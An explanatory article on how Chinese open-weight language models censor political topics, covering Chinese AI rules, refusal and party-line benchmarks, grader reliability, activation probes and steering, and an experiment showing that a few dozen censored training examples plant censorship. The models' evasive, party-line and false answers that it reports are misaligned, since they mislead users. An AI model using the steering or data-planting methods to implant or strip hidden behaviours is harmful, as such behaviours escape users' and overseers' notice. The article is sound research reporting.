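# How Chinese language models censor political topics internally, and how the censorship is removed

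## Where the censorship sits: law, service filters and model weights

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run, inspect and change, because its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers set during training, are public. Some of the most widely used come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series, and DeepSeek. On subjects that Chinese authorities restrict, such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the status of Taiwan or the treatment of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, these models often refuse to answer, evade the question or repeat the government's position. Users far outside China encounter this behaviour. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads by August 2026, and data from the developer platform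 OpenRouter showed that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of global usage in late 2024 to more than 45 per cent by June 2026. Researchers outside the companies can also examine the public weights to look for the source of the behaviour.

A model asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 can decline to answer, change the subject, give a fluent answer that keeps to the official line, or say that soldiers killed several hundred people. When CBS News asked Qwen about the events, the model often refused and added a reminder that questions should comply with the relevant laws. In CBS News's other examples, a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, whom dissidents use as a stand-in for Xi Jinping, led to a change of subject, with a warning about respectful language and a pointer towards "other questions about China's development". A question about forced labour camps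 for Uyghurs drew the official line, with a flat denial and a mention of vocational training centres. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) reports getting something closer to a factual account by altering the internal state of a DeepSeek model while it ran. The model had at first withheld an answer, but then listed reasons why the Tiananmen killings are a taboo topic, including government censorship.

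### The Chinese rules

China has no comprehensive AI law, as its Supreme People's Court noted in September 2026 (Qazinform, *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*). It does have narrower rules that affect political answers, mainly the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA provides an English translation under the same title (2023). Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The article doesn't name any events, but an account of the 1989 killings could count as harming the nation's image, and an argument for Taiwanese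 independence could count as inciting separatism.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service, but there is no rule on publishing weights. The Measures therefore do not apply to someone in Berlin who runs Qwen on their own computer. The developer is usually covered, because it also wants to offer a chatbot in China, and it has little commercial reason to train a second, less censored model for foreign downloads. This is most likely how China's content rules come to affect the weights people download abroad, though the Measures do not require it.

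Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities (Article 17). The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to undergo the assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). The procedure is in regular use, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 72 services newly registered under the Measures in a single notice of May 2026. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model through further training, so the law covers the model's weights as well as its output.

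The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the Chinese authorities issued in April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of a technical document of February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the final text in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek both appear among the drafting organisations, so two of the firms whose models researchers now dissect helped to write the test. An appendix sets out 31 types of risk, and the first group follows Article 4 almost word for word. Providers build their own banks of test questions around these risks and update them at least monthly. Assessors then sample from the training text and from the model's answers:

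| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training text, by software | 10% of the data of each type | at least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
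| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | at most 5% refused |

The questions in the bottom row, which a model should not refuse, must include some on China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A model trained to refuse every question about Chinese politics would fail this check, while one that answered freely might fail the 90 per cent check, because answers that harm the national image count against it. Answers that follow the approved line pass both. The pass marks thus give developers a reason to prefer party-line answers to blanket refusal, at least on questions that are not openly hostile. This is an inference from the rules, and no company has documented training its model for this reason.

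The standard's practical force is less clear. The entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) in a commercial catalogue of Chinese standards lists it as "Recommended", and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts in an industry that releases models so quickly. But the standard's introduction ties it to filing and registration, which a public chatbot cannot easily avoid. Regulators also pay attention to training as well as output. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported the Cyberspace Administration's statement that the operators of Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and two other chatbots had tightened their review of both. The campaign's stated targets were fabricated news, vulgar or violent material, impersonation and harm to minors, so it is weak evidence about political questions.

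The standard puts everything under the heading of safety. (The Chinese word, *anquan*, can also mean security.) CSET's translators, introducing *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft companion standard on training data, say that safety here includes censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. Researchers disagree about where safety ends and censorship begins. Much of the technical work on refusal deals only with requests that could help someone do harm, and treats the refusals as a safeguard. Cyberey and Evans apply "censorship" to both those refusals and political ones. They argue that both kinds of training aim to stop outputs the trainer does not want, and that the choice of name depends on the observer's values. In this descriptive sense, "censorship" means a restriction on what a model will tell its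 users, whether or not the restriction is a good one. This usage is practical because it leaves open whether a model handles a question about Tiananmen and a request for bomb-making instructions by the same internal means, which has to be settled by experiment.

### Three layers, two of which travel

Censorship can enter at three points between the raw text and the user's screen. The earliest is the training text, from which a model first learns language and facts. Under the standard, a provider must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter the rest with keywords, automatic classifiers and manual checks. A model can't learn a fact that has been filtered out of every document, but filtering probably doesn't go that far in practice. The standard allows foreign text, and a corpus passes the manual check with up to 4 per cent unacceptable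 material. Accounts of the 1989 killings make up far less than 4 per cent of any general collection of text, so a corpus could pass with all of them still in it.

After pretraining, a model can continue a document but has no settled way of answering questions, so developers post-train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. Under the standard, providers may use this stage to fine-tune the model on specially annotated safety data. They may also test it on the bank of risky questions, train it further and test it again. Unlike filtering the training text, post-training may leave the facts in the model even when it has learned to decline a question or answer it in a set way.

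Finally, the company can place filters around a hosted service. Under the standard, providers use keywords and classifiers to screen what users type, and they suspend people who repeatedly enter banned material. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and is updated weekly. Cyberey and Evans mention two other methods that work while a model is in use. The operator can give the model a system instruction, which is text supplied alongside the user's question, and can use a second language model to check questions and answers for undesired content.

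A download contains the results of the first two layers but not the third. Training changes the parameters, which are what the user downloads. The keyword list and the inspecting model are separate programs that stay on the company's servers. For models that run on a phone, the standard requires a module that checks output against a keyword library, but that module is part of the product built around the model, not part of the weights.

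Companies cannot meet the standard with filters alone, even though filters are easier to update and do not risk damaging the model. The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's own output, which a note defines as output that "has not been otherwise processed", so a model that answers frankly would fail even behind a strict filter. A company that takes the test seriously therefore has to put much of the censorship in the weights.

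Tests through a company's own app or interface are therefore hard to interpret. A tester who asks the Tiananmen question and gets an apology cannot tell whether a keyword filter caught the question before the model received it, a second model discarded a frank answer, or the weights produced the apology. CBS News does not say whether it questioned Alibaba's service or a downloaded copy, so the reminder about laws and regulations cannot be traced to a particular layer. In the same report, Hirundo, an Israeli company, claims that editing Qwen's weights cut the share of censored or slanted answers to sensitive political prompts from 89.8 to 2.8 per cent. If that is right, most of the behaviour was in the weights, but the figures are the company's own and it has a product to promote.

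Experiments on the weights themselves provide better evidence. Cyberey and Evans studied three models of different sizes that DeepSeek had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the output of DeepSeek-R1, its large reasoning model. They had direct access to the models' internal states, with no company service in between, and all three models still refused politically sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. This shows that censorship remains in the downloaded models, but it could have come from either Qwen2.5 or the R1 output. Tests of this kind also leave out the filters that a user of the hosted service would face.

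### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

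An activation is a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a vector with the same number of entries, which researchers usually scale to have length 1. Some directions appear to track a recognisable property, such as how ready the model is to refuse. The dot product measures how much of a direction an activation contains. It is calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the number in the same position in the direction, then adding up the results.

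For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, the direction might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The activation (2, 1, 3) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, so it contains a lot of the direction. The activation (−1, 4, 0.5) gives −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2, so it contains almost none. Its largest entry, 4, has no effect because the direction has a zero in that position.

Raw dot products have no natural zero point, so Cyberey and Evans first subtract a reference activation. If *h* is the activation of the last token in a prompt, *h₀* the average activation over prompts on which the model leans clearly neither way, and *v* the direction, their measure is

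(*h* − *h₀*) · *v*

A positive value means that the activation leans towards refusal, and a negative value means that it leans towards compliance. On prompts set aside for checking, Cyberey and Evans found a "decent correlation" between this value and refusals in the model's output. Finding *v* is a separate problem. They also present the idea that refusal lies along a single line as an assumption.

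Researchers often measure a chat model's activations at the last token of the prompt because of the chat template. Software wraps each question in special markers, one to open the user's turn and another to open the assistant's, and the model learned during post-training to behave as an assistant within this format. At the final marker, the model has processed the whole question but written nothing, so whatever inclines it to refuse should already be present in the activations there. Leaving out the template, or changing how it ends, tests the model under conditions that post-training did not prepare it for, and the same weights may then behave differently.

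Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before they answer. A pair of markers encloses the reasoning, and the template that Cyberey and Evans used ends with the opening marker, so the model starts by writing its reasoning. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens with ordinary activations, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it in full, whereas OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model and showed users a summary. During post-training, DeepSeek assessed R1's entire response for safety, including the reasoning. A political restriction can therefore act on the reasoning, the answer, or both.

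## What censored answers look like and how they are counted

To find the source of censorship inside a model, researchers first have to decide which answers count as censored. Refusals are easy to recognise, but a fluent answer that describes a crackdown and leaves out the killings is harder to spot. Studies that count only refusals can reach different conclusions from studies that grade the content.

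Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. The subjects came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked one by one. The wording is plain, usually "Please tell me about" and then a name or an event. Most models received each question in 100 separate conversations. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts: an answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The results for questions in Chinese were:

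| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | about 18% (worked out from the regression) |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | about 8% |
| Five American models | 0 to 3% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One answer on internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. A few were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

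Such an invention may come from ignorance, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, and the GPT models also got some questions completely wrong. The evidence for a gap in accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for a gap in refusals. In the regression table of their supplement, Pan and Xu find no significant difference in inaccuracy between GPT-3.5 and either BaiChuan or ChatGLM. However, BaiChuan refused most of the questions, so it may have had fewer chances to be wrong.

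Answer length is a weak sign of censorship when comparing different models. The Chinese models wrote less on average even with refusals removed, but ChatGLM's remaining answers averaged 447 characters, more than GPT-4's roughly 385. Comparing the same model's answers to different sets of questions works better. Pan and Xu class 30 of their questions as less sensitive, including those on China's charity law, Xi Jinping and George Orwell's *1984*. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on these questions and about 405 on the full set, a decrease of nearly a third, compared with about an eighth for GPT-4o. DeepSeek apparently wrote less on sensitive subjects even when it did answer.

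Refusals also cluster by subject. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, including Tiananmen, followed by Uyghurs and Tibetans, then protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, government policies or historical disasters such as the famine of 1959 to 1961. The refusal rate for "Chinese politics" therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

### Country of origin or language of the question

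The Chinese rules are one explanation for the gap between Chinese and American models. Another is that Chinese models learn from Chinese-language internet text that censors have already filtered, so they would avoid these subjects even if no company had trained them to. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, American models should refuse often when asked in Chinese, and Chinese models should refuse less often in English. Every model refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

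This weakens the training-text explanation but doesn't rule it out, because models carry much of what they learn in one language over to others. A Chinese model trained largely on Chinese text could therefore show the effects in English too. If the cause were weaker technology, Chinese users' tastes or a generally cautious style, Chinese models should also refuse more on the 30 less sensitive questions, and by a similar margin. The gap on those questions was much smaller.

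Pan and Xu also point out that ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could equally explain its openness. They describe their study as observational and do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, and they queried the models through programming interfaces, where a company's filters may still affect the answers. In manual tests they saw Ernie Bot close a conversation and erase it from the user's history, which a model's weights could not do alone. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) therefore study the hosted services separately in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

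Training text probably affects the content of answers, including those of Western models, so a model can pick up a slant without learning to refuse. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that traced Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, and suggests that the effects of China's information controls reach beyond Chinese-built AI. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship in every model it covers, using a classifier that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91 per cent accuracy.

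### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

A list of questions about China can measure a model's caution about harm instead of political censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party and found that o3-mini-high censored about 83 per cent of them, although its developer, OpenAI, has no reason to protect the Party. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so any model with ordinary safety training would decline them.

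They addressed this by filtering their questions. They drew sensitive subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions on those subjects from Reddit and Twitter and generated others with GPT-4o. They dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept only those that DeepSeek-R1 censored, about 10,030 in English. R1's censorship rate on the final set is therefore 100 per cent by construction and does not measure how often R1 censors in general. A separate set of 30 questions on each of 96 subjects is a better guide to that. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects, and its lowest rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward. These subjects also came from the archive of deleted articles, so the high rates apply to material already known to be sensitive.

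*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses matched pairs instead. Each of 32 sensitive prompts has a counterpart with the same structure about an event elsewhere. Tiananmen is paired with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. The prompts range from neutral to provocative. A model that avoids accusations or descriptions of violence in general should avoid both halves of a pair, so the difference between the rates for the two halves isolates the effect of the political topic. On 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese half and answered the other.

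Frank ran the pairs on 46 models and obtained usable data from 38. The two rates differed by less than about 10 percentage points in 29 of these, including every GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama model in the screen. The difference exceeded 20 points in four: Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (74 points each), Amazon's Nova (38) and a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan (21). DeepSeek v3.1 was among four with moderate gaps. Chinese origin is a poor predictor of a large gap by itself, since Nova is American and several Chinese models showed no appreciable gap.

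The Qwen3-8B figure appears to conflict with the rest of the paper, where the same model refuses only 12.5 per cent of the English prompts. The screen may have counted party-line answers as censored, which would explain the difference, but Frank does not reconcile the two numbers.

An earlier version of the screen used eight prompts instead of 32 and gave very different results. With the larger set, the gap fell from 88 points to 9 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2, from 75 to −3 for one version of DeepSeek v3, and from 61 to zero for MiniMax. ERNIE's rose from −50 to 74. Frank attributes these changes to noise, since with eight prompts a single changed answer moves the rate by 12.5 points. But noise from too few prompts can't fully explain ERNIE's change. A gap of −50 on eight prompts means four more refusals on the Western side than on the Chinese side. Even if ERNIE had then refused all 24 additional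 Chinese prompts and none of their Western counterparts, the gap would be 20 out of 32, or 62.5 points. To reach 74, the second run must have used different prompts, received different answers to the same ones, or lost some answers to errors.

### The same model in two languages

Frank also tested the open-weight models with 16 prompts in Chinese. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 English prompts with accurate historical detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. When prompted in Chinese, the same model refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. One table gives its refusal rate on the Chinese prompts as 18.8 per cent, but another lists four refusals out of 16, which is 25 per cent.

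Most of the other models in the comparison also did worse in Chinese, but some of that difference could come from tone rather than language. The English prompts range from neutral to provocative, while the Chinese prompts are all accusatory or provocative. This problem doesn't affect the result for GLM-Z1, which also answered the provocative English prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 illustrates the problem. It refused no prompts in English and 18.8 per cent in Chinese, although Microsoft has no obvious reason to censor Chinese politics. Phi-4 refused only the more harshly worded prompts, whereas the Chinese models that refused Tiananmen questions did so even when the wording was neutral.

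Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their 10,030 prompts. R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. They had selected prompts that were censored in English, so the rates in other languages could only be the same or lower, and these figures cannot show whether R1 censors less in English than in Chinese. The order of the three translated languages is more informative, and it fits with training that focused mostly on Chinese.

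CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures how many of the Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, level with a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, but only 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, an earlier CAISI evaluation gave DeepSeek V3.1 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. CAISI enlarged its question set between the two evaluations, so Kimi's higher scores do not show that it is worse than V3.1.

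CAISI is not neutral either. It is part of NIST, which announced the DeepSeek results with a statement by the Commerce Secretary about "American vs. adversary AI" and the dangers of relying on foreign models. Still, CAISI and Frank found language effects in the same direction.

The CAISI figures also weaken Pan and Xu's argument when it is applied to party-line answers. V3.1's agreement with talking points is 7 points higher in Chinese than in English. The gap between V3.1 and the American models is 9 or 10 points in Chinese but only 2 or 3 in English. The language gap here is not much smaller than the country gap, so training text remains a more plausible partial cause of party-line answers than of refusals. However, post-training in Chinese could produce the same pattern, and Frank's results for two Zhipu models suggest that it might. On a scale where 5 is pure party line, GLM-Z1 averaged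 3.75 in Chinese and GLM-4 only 1.08. The two models have the same architecture but different post-training. If they also share their pretraining, the difference in their scores must have arisen after it.

### What a refusal count misses

Party-line answers are far more common than refusals in several of these models. Of the censored answers in the R1 set, Naseh and colleagues classify 97.3 per cent as standardised statements favourable to China and 2.7 per cent as refusals. Asked for the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come. A search for apologies would have missed nearly all of these answers. *Guided Intelligence*, by the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, similarly describes Chinese models as using content to guide opinion as well as blocking it.

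Frank followed the balance between the two through Alibaba's Qwen series. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, graded each answer from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts). On the 16 Chinese prompts the results were:

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
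| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on the matched Western questions. Qwen3.5 gives the most censored answers of the series, but looks the least censored if measured only by refusal rate. Users get no apology to tell them that something is missing. The pattern fits the Chinese standard, which favours approved answers over blanket refusal.

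This is weak evidence of a trend. The refusal rate rose before it fell, and the models differ in size as well as date. With only 16 prompts, one refusal changes the rate by 6.25 percentage points. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a difference as large as four refusals against none would arise by chance about one time in ten. Pooling the two Qwen3.5 models lowers that to about one in a hundred, but they answered the same prompts and probably shared much of their training.

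The rise in the score is even weaker evidence. It starts close to the top of the scale, and the average leaves out refusals. If Qwen3-8B refused the most delicate questions and Qwen3.5 gave the party line on them, the average could rise without the series handling the other questions any differently. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were also short scripted replies that Gemini tagged as refusal-like. Frank calls the trend suggestive. Four models from one company are too few to show that the industry is moving from refusals to party-line answers, but they show that a model can have a refusal rate of zero and still be heavily censored.

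### How far to trust the graders

Pan and Xu count an answer as a refusal if it contains one of a few Chinese phrases, such as those for "sorry" or "I cannot", and is no longer than 100 characters. The limit excludes long answers that happen to contain an apology, but it also excludes long refusals. The method agrees with human and model evaluations more than 90 per cent of the time. Their accuracy grading, a harder task, agrees with human readers 83 per cent of the time, so grading errors could easily be as large as the 2-point differences between some of the models.

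Recognising party-line and evasive answers requires a reader who understands them, and most studies use a judge model. Frank tested two such judges on 96 answers from models whose activations he had altered. Gemini labelled 43 of the answers (45 per cent) evasive in the Party's favour, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 32 per cent and a human reader 16 per cent. If the human was right, the judges found two to three times as many evasive answers as they should have. The human agreed with Gemini on 14 of its 43 and labelled most of the other 29 partly factual, vague or accurate. A second human reader agreed closely with the first on this label, so an unclear category is unlikely to explain the gap. The judges apparently mistook incomplete answers for evasive ones. They did well on Tiananmen and disagreed most on the Uyghurs.

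Human readers have their own limits, which Frank measures with Cohen's kappa. If *p* is the share of answers on which two readers agree and *e* the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two readers who agree on 90 per cent of answers, where chance would give 50, score 0.8. Frank's two readers labelled 128 Chinese-language answers from four models:

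| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.00 |
| Party-line | 0.79 |
| Accurate | 0.68 |
| Wrong facts | 0.54 |
| Evasive | 0.40 |

Refusals are easy to count because readers never disagree about them, and this partly explains why researchers count them so often. Counts of party-line answers are nearly as reliable, but counts of evasive answers are not, so any result that depends on them deserves suspicion.

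The human readers marked 94 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as party-line and none of GLM-4's, in line with Gemini's average scores of 4.33 and 1.08. The counts in the paper imply that half of the 128 answers came from runs with an unrelated change to the model, so each model faced 16 different prompts rather than 32. Nobody checked Qwen3.5's perfect 5.00 against human labels. Gemini tends to over-report, which could have inflated that score, but hardly enough to turn neutral answers into fives, since it scored GLM-4's answers and the answers to the Western questions as neutral.

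### Finding topics nobody thought to ask about

All of these tests start from a list of known subjects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a crawler that gets the list from the model itself. The crawler moves from one forbidden subject to the next, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

The crawl begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic". The program prompts the model about it and supplies the opening words of the reply, so that the model continues with a list of related terms. The program takes the first ten and discards those close in meaning to terms it already has. Because a model can list a subject as forbidden and still discuss it freely, the program tests each new term by having the model write six requests about it and then try to answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the program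 adds the term to the list of forbidden terms and can use it to start another round. Afterwards a language model groups the terms into topics.

Rager and colleagues tested their crawler on Tulu-3-8B because its forbidden topics were already public. The model is open, and its published safety training data covers 36 refusal topics. According to the abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the table of results adds up to 30, which matches the 83 per cent given in the text. Asking Tulu-3 to list its forbidden topics found 28, two fewer than the table's total, and took fewer prompts. Both methods missed mostly matters of style, such as requests for the model to share a dream.

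The crawler did better on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's output. Direct questions revealed none of the political topics this model refuses. The crawler found that it refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system, Covid-19 and censorship, all of which the original Llama accepted. But the crawler only looks for refusals, so it would probably find very little on a model like Qwen3.5.

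This result conflicts with *R1dacted*, where six models distilled from R1 each censored at most 0.3 per cent of the 10,030 prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter one only 0.15 per cent. Cyberey and Evans, however, had found frequent political refusals in distilled models. The methods account for some of the gap, because the crawler searches for refusals and lists their topics, while *R1dacted* reports the share of English questions censored, and most of those questions came from social media. Language may account for more of it. Frank's readers marked 78 per cent of the Chinese answers from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model as party-line, although the model refused none of his English prompts. Distillation may also sometimes loosen the party line. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an open DeepSeek model denied there was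 evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it said that the state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities.

DeepSeek's distillation used about 800,000 examples. If few of them were censored answers, that could explain the low English rates. To test how many censored answers it takes to make a model censor, Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. With ten, it censored 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent when all ten used the same refusal sentence. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. Thirty examples in about a thousand is equivalent to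 roughly 24,000 in DeepSeek's set, so the experiment does not show whether a few dozen would have any effect among 800,000.

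## How a model recognises a sensitive question

A model can treat a question about Tiananmen differently from one about Kent State only if its activations differ between the two. Some difference is expected, because the model has to represent each question's topic to answer it. It is harder to establish whether the model has a shared internal marker of sensitivity for Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and whether a model with such a marker will also censor. Frank studied both questions with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations.

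### Training a probe

Frank used 24 sensitive prompts on six topics and 24 controls. As in Frank's behavioural tests, each control is a parallel question about somewhere else. *How Alignment Routes*, a follow-up paper (Frank, 2026), for example, pairs a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall, and a question about whether Xi Jinping is a dictator with one about Vladimir Putin.

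As the model processes each prompt, software records the last token's activation at every layer. This gives 48 activations per layer, each a list of 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B. The 24 sensitive prompts get the label +1 and the 24 controls get −1. A linear probe has one weight for each number in an activation. It classifies a prompt as sensitive if the dot product of its weights *w* and the activation *h* is positive, and as a control if it is negative.

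Training consists of finding the weights. Frank's probe is a ridge classifier, for which the standard formula is

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

*X* is the table of activations, with one row per prompt and one column per entry, and *X*ᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped. *y* is the list of 48 labels. *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. These weights minimise the sum of the squared differences between the probe's outputs and the labels, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The second term discourages large weights because they would make the probe react strongly to accidental features of a few prompts.

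To see what λ does, suppose there is one entry and two prompts, a sensitive one with the activation 2 and a control with −2. The formula reduces to *w* = 4 / (8 + λ). With λ close to zero, the weight is about 0.5 and the outputs are about 1 and −1, which match the labels. With λ = 8, the weight falls to 0.25 and the outputs shrink to 0.5 and −0.5. The outputs are closer to zero, but the probe still classifies both prompts correctly.

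### Why a perfect score on the training prompts means little

In every model, Frank's political probes correctly classified all the prompts they were trained on. A probe trained to separate prompts about food from prompts about technology also scored 100 per cent. A language model represents the subject of a text in some form, so a probe can separate almost any two subjects. The political probes' perfect scores are therefore not strong evidence that the models represent political sensitivity.

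Frank then shuffled the labels, so that "sensitive" and "control" no longer corresponded to anything in the prompts, and the probes still reached 100 per cent. Unlike the food result, this score could not reflect a real difference between two subjects.

The reason is that the activations have far more dimensions than there are prompts. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points in any way, provided they don't lie in a row. With four points this can fail. If they form a square, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can generally split up to 4,097 points in any way. There are about 281 trillion ways to label 48 prompts, and each has a boundary that fits it. Phi-4-mini has the shortest activations of the models whose sizes Frank gives, and even its 3,072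 entries are 64 times the number of prompts.

The formula gives the same result. If *K* is the 48-by-48 table of dot products between the prompts' activations, the probe's outputs on its own training prompts are *K*(*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*y*. When λ is small compared with the entries of *K*, *K* and the inverse nearly cancel, so the outputs nearly equal *y*, whatever labels *y* contains. Training accuracy therefore measures how freely the probe can fit labels. Frank compares these checks to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 for the same problem.

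### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

A better test is whether the probe works on a topic absent from its training. Frank sets aside one of the six topics and its controls, trains the probe on the other five, and has it classify the prompts from the missing topic. Frank repeats this for each topic and averages the six scores to get the result for that layer. A probe that had only memorised its training prompts would do no better than chance on the missing topic.

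In the latest version of the paper, the models score between 93.8 and 100 per cent at their best layer. Accuracy starts to rise around layer 3 and levels off by about layer 12. Some topics score lower, at 81 per cent (13 correct out of 16) or 88 per cent (7 out of 8).

These groups are small. The sizes Frank lists add up to 24 rather than 48, so they probably count only the sensitive prompts. The smallest group, listed as two, would then contain four prompts including its controls. The averages also seem to weight every topic equally, because a score of 99.0 per cent is impossible on 48 pooled prompts but matches the average of five perfect topics and one with a single mistake in 16. If so, one mistake in a group of four lowers a model's result by about 4 points. The differences between models therefore amount to a few prompts and do not support a ranking.

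Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the scores, which probably inflates the figures a little, because the highest of several dozen noisy results tends to be too high. A fairer method would choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure accuracy on another. A probe that guessed at random would get 42 or more of 48 prompts right about once in 20 million tries. The real odds are less extreme because prompts on the same topic resemble one another, but choosing among a few dozen layers still can't account for scores this high.

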